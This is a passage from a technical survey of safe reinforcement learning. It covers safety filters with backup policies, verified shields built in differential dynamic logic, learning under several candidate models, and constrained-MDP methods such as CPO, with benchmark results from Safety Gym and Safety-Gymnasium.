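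For the car with braking strength B, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2B), the distance it would have left after an emergency stop. The condition then limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

With B = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s and α = 1 per second, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres from the wall but not accelerate. At 50 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it has to brake fully. With α = 10, it may hold its speed until it is 42 metres from the wall, like the digital controller in the first section. Raising α gives the agent more freedom but makes the ride less smooth.

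Finding h is the main difficulty. The distance d alone is not enough, because it is still positive at 30 metres, where the crash is already unavoidable. Using a backup policy avoids the need for a formula. The engineer supplies a small base set of states in which a known controller keeps the machine safe indefinitely, such as those in which the car stands still. The engineer also supplies a backup policy that steers towards this set. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and counts that state as safe if the simulated run reaches the base set within a time limit T without entering the unsafe set. The filter then permits only actions after which the backup policy can still do this.

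Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that this only shifts the difficulty to designing a good backup policy. If the backup policy brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the filter keeps it out of many safe states. A short time limit has a similar effect. With T = 4 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s never counts as safe, however far away the wall is, because it takes six seconds to stop even under full braking.

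In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) improve the backup while the agent trains. Their method, RLBUS, adds a neural network to the engineer's backup policies and rewards it for runs with a large safety margin. At first the network's manoeuvres may fail, but this is harmless because the filter relies on a backup only if its simulated run succeeds. As the network improves, the agent can explore more states. RLBUS updates the network only between episodes, so an update cannot remove an escape route the machine is relying on.

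They tested it on a simulated pendulum with a limited motor. The engineer's two backup policies cover small regions around the upright and horizontal positions. The reward is highest at about 46 degrees from upright, which the agent could not safely reach with only those policies. After training, the network's safe region included this position. The agent never violated the safety limits during training, and it earned more reward than with the two original backups. The same learning algorithm without a filter violated the limits repeatedly. But the pendulum has only two state variables, and the safety proof assumes exact equations of motion.

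Another option is to search for a new escape manoeuvre at every step using model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses this approach to avoid computing a safe set in advance. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and planning ahead can be too slow, as in Zhou and colleagues' driving simulation. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses predictive control only during training, to set safe limits on the agent's actions. In operation, it uses a filter that needs less computation and is based on a bound on how sharply the system's behaviour can change.

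### Does filtering harm learning?

A filter that substitutes the nearest safe action can keep the agent from learning which unsafe actions are closer to safe. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, the car has to brake at 5 m/s². If the agent proposes 1 or 4 m/s², the filter substitutes 5 either way and the agent receives the same reward, so it cannot tell that 4 was closer. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its estimated value, but an accurate estimate has no slope here because all the unsafe proposals have the same value. In a simplified quadrotor example, the policy's proposals never became safe, and the filter's substitutes were not the best actions available.

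The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's proposed action and its replacement. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including experiments with real quadrotors, that such penalties often work better than constant ones or none. But a penalty also changes the agent's objective, which may be why the penalised agents on the 15 × 9 grid learned a worse path.

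The filter's corrections can also be unpleasant. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions abrupt braking and aggressive steering, and proposes changing the agent's action earlier, when that action might lead to an intervention.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that filtering need not reduce the performance the agent eventually reaches. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the machine into the losing set. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe policy safe, so the highest possible return with the filter is that of the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs will approach this return, provided that training starts outside the losing set, rewards are bounded, the environment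 does not change and the same filter stays on after training.

This answers only part of the objection. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, and action aliasing could still slow learning or stall an algorithm that lacks a convergence guarantee. An overcautious filter can also lower performance permanently. With the weak backup policy, the car has to start braking 80 metres from the wall, so however long it trains, it can't arrive as quickly as a car that may start braking at 42 metres.

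Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in the benchmark Safety Gymnasium. The car drives to a goal between pillars in one task and circles quickly inside a square wall in the other. They could not compute an exact safe set, so they learned a fallback policy and built two filters. The first simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the car can come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. The second filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the state is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than an unfiltered agent or an agent trained under a limit on average cost committed.

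Agents trained with either filter reached a final return at least as high as that of the two comparison agents. In the circling task, the car with the simulating filter also learned much faster, probably because the reward for speed leads an unfiltered agent to hit the wall. These results are good evidence against the claim that filtering generally harms learning, but they do not test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect and the best possible safe return is unknown.

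The agent needs to train with the filter on. On a drone task, Yun and colleagues found that adding their filter only after training kept the drone safe but made its tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no test flight was safe. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter for high-dimensional systems, also reports lower returns when the policy does not train through the filter.

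### Systems with many state variables

The most permissive filter requires the exact losing set, but computing that set by elimination leads to the same exponential growth as ReachECO's cells. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact methods on continuous systems at about six variables.

Yun and colleagues avoid the grid by learning the backup policy first. They prove safety only for a small base set around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller is enough. Training then has two phases:

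1. A backup policy learns to reach the base set quickly without entering the unsafe set. A run that arrives safely after N steps scores βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, and any other run scores zero.
2. The backup policy is now fixed, and the agent learns its actual task behind a filter that relies on it. The filter is part of the policy, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal affects the substituted action.

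A poor backup policy makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe, so the backup policy does not have to be proven safe. The filter simulates one run per decision, and the computation needed for the most demanding part grows with the cube of the number of state variables rather than exponentially. Runs in the first phase can end in the unsafe set, so that phase should be run in a simulator. In the second phase, the agent trains safely from the start.

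The main test is a simulated drone with ten state variables that has to fly a vertical loop. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres but the ceiling is at 3, so the drone has to depart from the ideal path. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and flew 1,000 test episodes per trained policy:

| Method | Typical position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 0.59 m | 100% |
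| Filter with hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Control barrier function | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations, no filter | 1.00 m | 47.3% |

The two backup filters differ mainly in how much they allow. The hand-designed backup policy could recover from 60 per cent of the states relevant to the task, and the learned one from 84 per cent. Near the ceiling, the figures were 36 and 69 per cent. The more permissive filter halved the error, which fits the theorem of Oh and colleagues well. Computing time was modest: 40 minutes for the backup policy and just under 13 hours for the task on one graphics processor, then 0.6 milliseconds per decision.

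The guarantee assumes that the filter has an exact, deterministic model of the drone. The tests used the same model, so the perfect safety record does not show how well the filter would work in wind or with a worn motor. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

*FAITH* uses a learned filter that has no safety proof. An agent trained through the fixed filter was safe 99.98 per cent of the time in one environment and 100 per cent in another. But safety fell when the experimenters cut the maximum training penalty for violations to a quarter of its value.

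### When the model is wrong

Suppose the engineers compute the grid car's shield for dry ground, but the road is slippery. At d = 6 and v = 2, the shield allows the car to speed up. The car slides one cell farther than the model permits and arrives at d = 2 and v = 3. It will then crash even if it never slips again.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has a further weakness in this situation. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the system. After a win, every action is acceptable and the shield stops blocking anything. Engineers should therefore treat such behaviour as an alarm and switch to a cautious fallback controller. This helps if the first contradiction is harmless, but it comes too late for the car on the slippery road.

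A model that allows for slipping would have prevented the crash, but the car would have had to wait for nine free cells before speeding up. Data can reduce such restrictions by showing which behaviour the model has to include. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from data and trains the filter inside it, rewarding the filter for restricting the agent as little as possible. Errors in the learned model carry over to the filter. As in the adaptive cruise control of the next section, engineers can also start with several candidate models and let the filter permit only actions that are safe under every model still consistent with the data.

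## Adaptive cruise control learned under several proved models

Adaptive cruise control matches a car's speed to that of the car ahead. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used it to test a filter that relies on one proved model of the two cars. After every action, the filter also checks whether the cars still behave as the model predicts. Their next method starts from several candidate models, because engineers often don't know in advance which is right.

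### A proof in differential dynamic logic

Both methods use differential dynamic logic, a language for proving properties of machines in which a computer makes decisions and physics does the rest. A typical safety claim has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

In words, if the machine starts in a state that satisfies init, it satisfies safe after any number of control cycles. Each cycle consists of a decision by the controller (ctrl) and a period of motion under differential equations (plant). For the car approaching a wall, with distance d, speed v, braking strength B and cycles of at most T seconds, the parts could be:

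- ctrl: brake fully, or coast if d − vT ≥ v²/(2B).
- plant: d′ = −v and v′ = a, where a is −B or 0, for at most T seconds or until the car stops.
- safe: d ≥ 0.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that every cycle preserves. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B), which means the car always has room to stop. Full braking preserves it because both sides of the inequality fall at the same rate, and coasting preserves it because the test before coasting leaves enough room for one more cycle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of such a proof. The proof covers unlimited time and every positive B and T without dividing the states into cells.

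The proved controller usually permits several actions, and reinforcement learning can find the best of them. To keep the agent to behaviour the proof covers, the ModelPlex tool derives two run-time monitors from the model. The controller monitor checks whether the proved controller could have chosen the proposed action. After the action, the model monitor checks whether the result matches the model's equations. For example, if B is 5 m/s², a car that brakes fully from 20 m/s for a tenth of a second should be travelling at 19.5 m/s.

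### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer call their 2018 method justified speculative control. While the model monitor accepts the last step, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If the model monitor rejects the step, the agent may speculate by choosing any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that a proof about a false model no longer justifies the restrictions.

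The agent provably stays safe throughout training if the model describes the environment accurately. In a simulated test, a simple learning algorithm trained for 100,000 steps, and the resulting policy was then run from 12,848 starting states. The car never crashed with the filter, but crashed from 10,492 starting states without it. However, the filtered car lost track of the car ahead from 12,375 starting states and followed it steadily from only 473. The unfiltered car followed steadily from 72, so filtering helped the agent learn, but neither policy was a useful cruise control.

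In a second test, the simulator had a 5 per cent probability of moving the cars two units closer together, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The filtered policy then crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on the length of training. A variant rewarded the agent for returning to states that fit the model. When the probability of a disturbance was 50 per cent, this variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original method from 41.

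These results are good, but no theorem guarantees them. Like the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the filter stops blocking actions as soon as the environment deviates from the filter's model.

### Updating a model together with its proof

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for such contradictions by proving several models safe before training. They generate these models with verification-preserving model updates, which turn a model and its safety proof into a new model with a new proof. KeYmaera X stores proofs as small programs called tactics, so software can edit a proof along with the equations and the controller.

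The paper describes five updates:

| Update | Change to the model | Change to the controller and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a parameter | Replaces an unknown constant, such as braking strength, with a measured value | Substitutes the same value |
| Approximating a worst case | Replaces a worst-case bound with a less cautious one from a series expansion | Adds a proof that the new bound is valid |
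| Adding a disturbance | Adds a noise term to the equations of motion | Adjusts the controller's safety conditions for the noise |
| Moving an obstacle | Lets a fixed obstacle move, for example in a circle | Keeps the machine clear of the whole circle |
| Learning linear dynamics | Finds equations that fit recorded data, with no initial model | Computes a safe controller and proves it safe |

This avoids the main fault of the data repair described earlier, which changed the data until the safety property held. Here, the equations come from data or from an engineer's view of how the world might differ, and the controller has to adapt to them. However, the formal definition of an update requires only that the new formula has a proof, not that it expresses the same safety property, so an engineer still has to check which property it expresses.

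### Learning by eliminating models

During training, the agent keeps a set of candidate models, each with its two monitors. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Use the model monitors to check the last transition, and discard every candidate that cannot explain it.
2. List the actions that are safe under all remaining candidates.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions.
4. Carry it out, observe the new state and reward, update the policy and return to step 1.

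Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and its effective braking is either 4 or 5 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop under the first model and 40 under the second. While both models remain in the set, the car must keep a clearance of at least 50 metres, or 52 if it is to coast for another tenth of a second before braking.

Coasting does not help the agent choose between the models, since both predict a constant speed. But one cycle of full braking lowers the speed to 19.6 m/s under the first model and 19.5 m/s under the second. If the car slows to 19.5 m/s, the agent discards the first model, which has the weaker brakes, and the clearance required at 20 m/s falls to 40 metres. If it slows to 19.6 m/s, the agent discards the second model, but the requirement stays at 50 metres because it was already based on the weaker brakes.

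In this example the agent will learn how strong the brakes are without trying to, because the filter forces the car to brake at about 52 metres. If the brakes turn out to be strong, the car can release them one cycle later and coast for more than ten metres. In other tasks, the agent might never take an informative action by chance, so the active version of the algorithm uses each model's prediction of the next state to find safe actions that would expose a wrong model. An elimination rate sets how often the agent must choose such an action instead of one chosen for reward.

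### The safety proof and its main assumption

The safety theorem assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model, meaning one that correctly describes how the real system responds to every action its proved controller permits. The proof works by induction over the control cycles:

1. Assume that the current state is safe and the accurate model is still in the set.
2. The agent's action is safe under every model in the set, so the accurate model's proved controller permits it.
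3. The real system moves as the accurate model allows. That model's proof covers every state it can reach, so the new state is safe.
4. The accurate model explains the transition, so the agent keeps it in the set. The same argument then applies to the next cycle.

The agent stays safe without knowing which model is accurate, even if it never eliminates the others. Eliminating them only makes the filter less restrictive.

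Fulton and Platzer also prove that, in the active version, the probability that a wrong model remains approaches zero. For this to hold, every state must have an action that is safe under all candidate models and exposes the wrong one. With ten wrong models and a 10 per cent chance of eliminating at least one per step, eliminating them all takes at most 100 steps on average. The condition is hard to meet. For example, when the car is standing still, braking does not reveal how strong the brakes are.

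Choosing an action that eliminates some model may not be enough either. In a counterexample from the paper, the agent can set a quantity x only once, to 0 or 1, and then observe it. The candidate models predict that x stays constant, grows at a rate of 5, or grows at a rate equal to x. Suppose x really stays constant. Starting at 1 refutes both wrong models, but starting at 0 refutes only the second, because the third also predicts that x remains at 0. The agent cannot then reset x to 1 to tell the remaining two apart.

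### 204 fewer crashes

The main experiment returns to cruise control, with an unknown factor p in the equations:

relative speed′ = p × commanded relative acceleration.

If p is below 1, the car brakes less than its controller commands. The simulator drew a new p for each episode and kept it constant within the episode. Fulton and Platzer combined two updates, one to add the factor p and one to fill in its value, and trained the agent for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. The agent had no crashes, compared with 204 under justified speculative control, and earned substantially more reward.

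The older method used a model that left out the unknown factor, while the new one used a set of models that included the right one. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of allowing for weak brakes, but it does not isolate the benefit of eliminating candidate models. A single cautious model that always assumed the weakest possible brakes should also have prevented the crashes. A more informative experiment would have measured how much more reward the elimination method earns than that cautious model, but the paper does not include this comparison.

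The proof also does not cover the whole implementation. ModelPlex produced the monitors as C code, which Fulton and Platzer translated into Python by hand. They also replaced continuous motion with a conservative discrete approximation. An error in either step could invalidate the guarantee. They chose Python for convenience, although VeriPhy, a verified compiler for such models, already existed.

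In a second test, the car had to cross an intersection with another car and then pass a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. The agent restored the full set of candidate models between the two tasks. This is safe if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second. The paper gives no crash counts for this test.

### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the candidate values for the car's braking deceleration are still 4 and 5 m/s², but the true value is 4.7 m/s². After one cycle of braking, the car travels at 19.53 m/s. Neither model predicts exactly this speed, so the agent discards both. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe according to every model in the set. When the set is empty, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm, taken literally, permits everything, as justified speculative control did.

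A denser list of candidate values makes the errors smaller but may still omit the true value. Candidates that cover ranges, such as 4 to 4.5 and 4.5 to 5 m/s², avoid this problem. Sensor noise can also eliminate the correct model. If the true braking strength is 4 m/s² and the speedometer reads 19.5 m/s when the speed is 19.6 m/s, the agent discards the correct value. It may then wait until it is 40 metres from the wall to brake from 20 m/s, and hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that observed states are exact.

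Conditions can also change, and an agent that discards the weaker value on a dry road does not restore it when rain starts. Resetting the set between episodes, or between tasks as at the intersection, helps only if conditions stay the same between resets. Fulton and Platzer note that updates can also generate new models during operation, but computing both the model and its proof takes time.

After its model has failed, the filter should probably keep blocking actions on a slippery road, because full braking is still the best available action. But the old restrictions could be harmful under a different mismatch, which Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) describe in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They found it when applying a proved highway model to an existing driving simulator. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed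 by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would "brake" by speeding up to 15.

The researchers trained a new network with direct control of the brakes. Differences between the simulator and the model would have switched off justified speculative control in most states, so they relaxed the model monitor to check only whether the current state was inside the model's safe region. The network had rarely seen a car brake hard in training. In 1,000 tests in which the car ahead did so, the network crashed 996 times without the filter and never with it.

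This is strong evidence for keeping the filter on through minor mismatches. But the relaxed check does not confirm that the simulator follows the model, so the safety theorem alone cannot explain the result. In other tests, the simulated car crashed 221 times even though it braked fully from states covered by the safety proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps. An earlier follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses only the controller monitor and does not check for mismatches.

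### When no action is safe under all candidates

The agent can also be left with no permitted actions while the accurate model is still in the set. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 45 metres if its brakes deliver 5 m/s², but not if they deliver 4 m/s². Under the weaker-braking model every action is unsafe, so none is permitted, although the car should obviously brake. Two candidate models can also require opposite actions. For example, one might predict that the car ahead will stop, and the other that the car behind will not slow down.

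Fulton and Platzer avoid both cases by assuming that at least one action is always available. This assumption is reasonable if all candidates share an escape manoeuvre, such as full braking, and the car starts far enough from the wall for all of them. Otherwise engineers have to prove separately that an action is always available.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) require this proof in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. Their method replaces the list of models with one model that has adjustable bounds, such as a lower bound on braking strength. Engineers must prove that a safe action exists wherever the invariant and the bounds hold, and that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. The filter starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as measurements arrive.

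The measurements may be noisy, so the filter subtracts a margin from their average, as in Saligrama's braking example. That example used 25 measurements and a tolerated risk of one per cent. If the tolerated risk is one in ten million instead, the lower bound on braking strength is about 4.5 m/s² and the required clearance is about 45 metres. With 100 measurements, the clearance falls to about 42 metres.

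Each new bound uses part of a fixed safety budget, so the chance of any violation stays below the chosen limit for the whole run. The agent can learn when to use this budget, but it must decide which measurements to combine without seeing their values. Otherwise it could select readings that make the brakes look strong. For the same reason, no measurement may count in more than one control cycle.

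Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive filter with a fixed one in the style of justified speculative control. The numbers are averages over three training runs:

| Simulated task | Return without filter | Return with fixed filter | Return with adaptive filter | Training crashes without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a known type of hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
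| Train on smoother tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither filter allowed a crash during training or testing. This comparison, which the 2019 experiment lacked, shows that learning about the environment can recover much of the reward lost to caution. The robot also learned to seek information by approaching the river, switching on its lamp and following the bank until it found the bridge. The robot with the fixed filter never learned to cross.

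The extra computation took less than 15 per cent of training time. The four case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

The true system must still fit the assumed form. In one train model, for example, the actual acceleration has to be a linear function of the commanded one, and the measurement noise has to follow a known distribution. Methods that learn statistical models of the dynamics, such as the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), similarly assume that a set of plausible models contains the true dynamics. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes this assumption as very common. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026)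 also requires the model's predicted range to include the true next state, and describes safe exploration as almost impossible when the environment is completely unknown.

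## Training under a limit on average cost

All the methods so far need a model of the machine, or a set of models that includes an accurate one. For a walking robot with a hundred sensor readings, engineers may have no model good enough for a proof. They can still detect when something goes wrong, record it as a cost and train the agent to keep the average cost below a limit. This requires no equations of motion and works on much larger systems. But it offers only the weakest guarantee in the first section's table, the bound on average cost, and agents often exceed that bound during training.

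### The constrained MDP

In a constrained MDP, the safety budget limits the total of a cost function, which gives every step a number, such as 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. There can be several cost functions, each with its own limit. The expected total cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where Cₜ is the cost of step t and γ is the discount factor. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. Some benchmarks leave out the discounting and simply add up the costs of an episode.

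Linear programming finds the best policy for a finite MDP with known probabilities (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*). The methods in this section are for neural-network policies in environments with unknown probabilities.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping costs separate from rewards. A rule against hitting people, for example, stays the same when the robot's task changes. The engineer still has to specify the cost correctly, because training doesn't teach the agent to avoid damage that the cost function leaves out.

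### What an average hides

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. A robot with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets this limit. A robot with no unsafe steps in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the 40th also meets it, since 1,000/40 = 25. If the cost measures tyre wear, the two robots are equally good. But if it counts steps with an overheated motor, and a motor burns out after 100 such steps in one episode, the first robot never loses a motor and the second loses one every 40 episodes.

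An agent trained under a limit on average cost can stay within the limit in most episodes and far exceed it in others. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a common penalty method on a simulated car that has to reach a goal. The cost stayed within the limit in 79 per cent of test episodes, but in 13 per cent it was more than four times the limit. The average over all episodes was 36.1, which is not typical of either group.

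A constraint can also limit the bad episodes directly. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average cost of the worst episodes. Over the worst one in 40 episodes, the steady robot's average cost is 25 and the other robot's is 1,000. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the average amount by which episodes exceed a budget. If this limit is zero, no episode may exceed the budget, because the excess is never negative. However, the usual benchmarks judge a policy by its average cost.

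### Adjusting the weight of a penalty

The simplest way to discourage costs is to multiply them by a fixed weight and subtract them from the reward, but the weight is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

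Lagrangian methods adjust the weight, λ, during training:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate its average cost J_C.
2. Change the policy to increase its reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative, and return to step 1.

The learning rate α sets how fast the weight changes. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 65 raises the weight by 0.4 per round, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

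The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In Achiam and colleagues' experiment, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose too quickly for the weight to adjust in time. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit, but they could lose much of their reward. In theory, the method guarantees only that the policy training converges to will stay within the limit.

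The weight also falls again once the policy is safe, so the reward can pull the policy back over the limit. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) consider this one of two likely reasons why costs swing around the limit. The other is that the agent's reward estimates are unreliable for safe behaviour it has rarely tried. Their method looks for small random changes to the policy's action that lower the predicted cost, and trains the policy towards the best of them. They report far fewer violations and smaller swings, with similar or better rewards. Unlike a shield, the method does not change the actions the agent carries out.

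Chance adds to the swings. Ray and colleagues updated their policies after every 30 or 60 episodes. If a policy has one disastrous episode in 40, a batch of 30 has a 47 per cent chance of containing none. The estimated cost is then zero and the penalty weight falls, although the policy is as dangerous as before.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, aims to respect the limit after every update. It predicts how a small change to the policy would affect the cost before making the change. The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of acting as its current policy usually does. The predicted cost of a new policy is

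J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where π is the current policy. The average covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there, so the agent can estimate it without running the new policy.

The prediction goes wrong if the new policy leads to different states. CPO therefore limits the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities to a step size δ. With δ = 0.01, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability everywhere can shift to about 57 and 43 per cent. Each update has five steps:

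1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how changes to the network's weights would affect the reward, the cost and the action probabilities.
3. Find the change that raises the predicted reward most while keeping the predicted cost within d and the divergence within δ.
4. If no such change exists, choose one that only reduces the cost.
5. Shrink the change until it meets the limits when checked against the recorded data, then apply it.

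Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, from a simple moving point to a humanoid. Besides the circle task, some robots had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO's cost settled close to the limit in every test, while the Lagrangian method's cost often rose above it or fell well below it. In most tests, both methods used a cost increased by the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This provided a safety margin, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

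### The worst-case bound in numbers

Achiam and colleagues also prove how far the cost can exceed the limit after one update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Typical settings are γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, use for CPO and six other methods. With ε = 1, the permitted excess is

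√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400.

If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore allows every policy, even one that is unsafe at every step. Reducing the permitted excess to 10 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly advance.

The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case over a long run. A step size of 0.01 lets the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by up to about 7 percentage points on average. Over 100 steps, the robot is then almost certain to leave its old path, and the bound must assume it ends up where the new policy does the most harm. Real updates rarely turn out this badly, so the evidence for CPO comes from its experiments.

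The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves the problem in step 3 exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to a constraint on more than the mean, notes that bounds of this kind leave out errors in estimating costs and advantages from sampled runs. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is. They did not use it because its steps could be too small when γ is close to 1.

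### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. In the design Ray and colleagues describe, a point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each of the nine combinations of robot and activity has one version without dangers and two with them, making 18 constrained tasks. The dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Their positions change at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

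Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit in the experiments was an average undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. This is much stricter than a discounted limit of 25. A robot that is unsafe at every 40th step reaches the undiscounted limit, but its discounted cost is about 2.5 with γ = 0.99.

Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore costs.

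| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but gave up at least two thirds of the reward. With the four-legged robot, they earned almost no reward. CPO kept more of the reward, but its cost stayed well above the limit, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder. Ray and colleagues had also left out the inflated cost, which may have put CPO at a disadvantage.

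Even a run that met the limit on average throughout training could do a lot of damage. The point and car robots trained for ten million steps, so the limit allowed 250,000 unsafe steps per run. Ray and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of standard methods that neither learn a model nor store past experience, because such agents must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out the cost incurred during training. *CSPO* (2026) is an exception because it also measures violations during training and the time until the policy becomes safe.

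### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and extended Safety Gym. They added new robots, tasks with camera images and tasks with several agents, along with a library of 16 algorithms. Their results include 20 navigation tasks, in which a policy's average cost may be above or below the limit after training:

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average reward relative to PPO |
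|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 6 of 20 | 0.36 |
| PPO with PID-controlled penalty | 11 of 20 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 0.67 |

Much as in the 2019 results, CPO earns more reward and breaks the limit more often. A PID-controlled penalty depends on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, how much excess has built up, and how fast the cost is changing. Ji and colleagues recommend it because it made strongly unsafe policies less common during training. But it also ended over the limit in more navigation tasks than the ordinary penalty did, so smaller swings did not reliably keep it within the limit.

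The methods do better when the only constraint is a speed limit. CPO met the cost limit in all six of these tasks, and the ordinary penalty met it in five. Ji and colleagues found much larger swings in the navigation tasks, which randomly placed obstacles make less predictable.

A penalty method can keep average cost close to the limit in navigation too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO with a Lagrangian penalty ended with average costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20. But its reward was only 1.8 for pushing a box and 2.6 for pressing buttons, compared with 23.5 for reaching a goal. The paper therefore favors setting the limit according to each task's difficulty. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, but on a real machine the limit has to be based on how much damage is acceptable, even if no useful policy can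 meet it.

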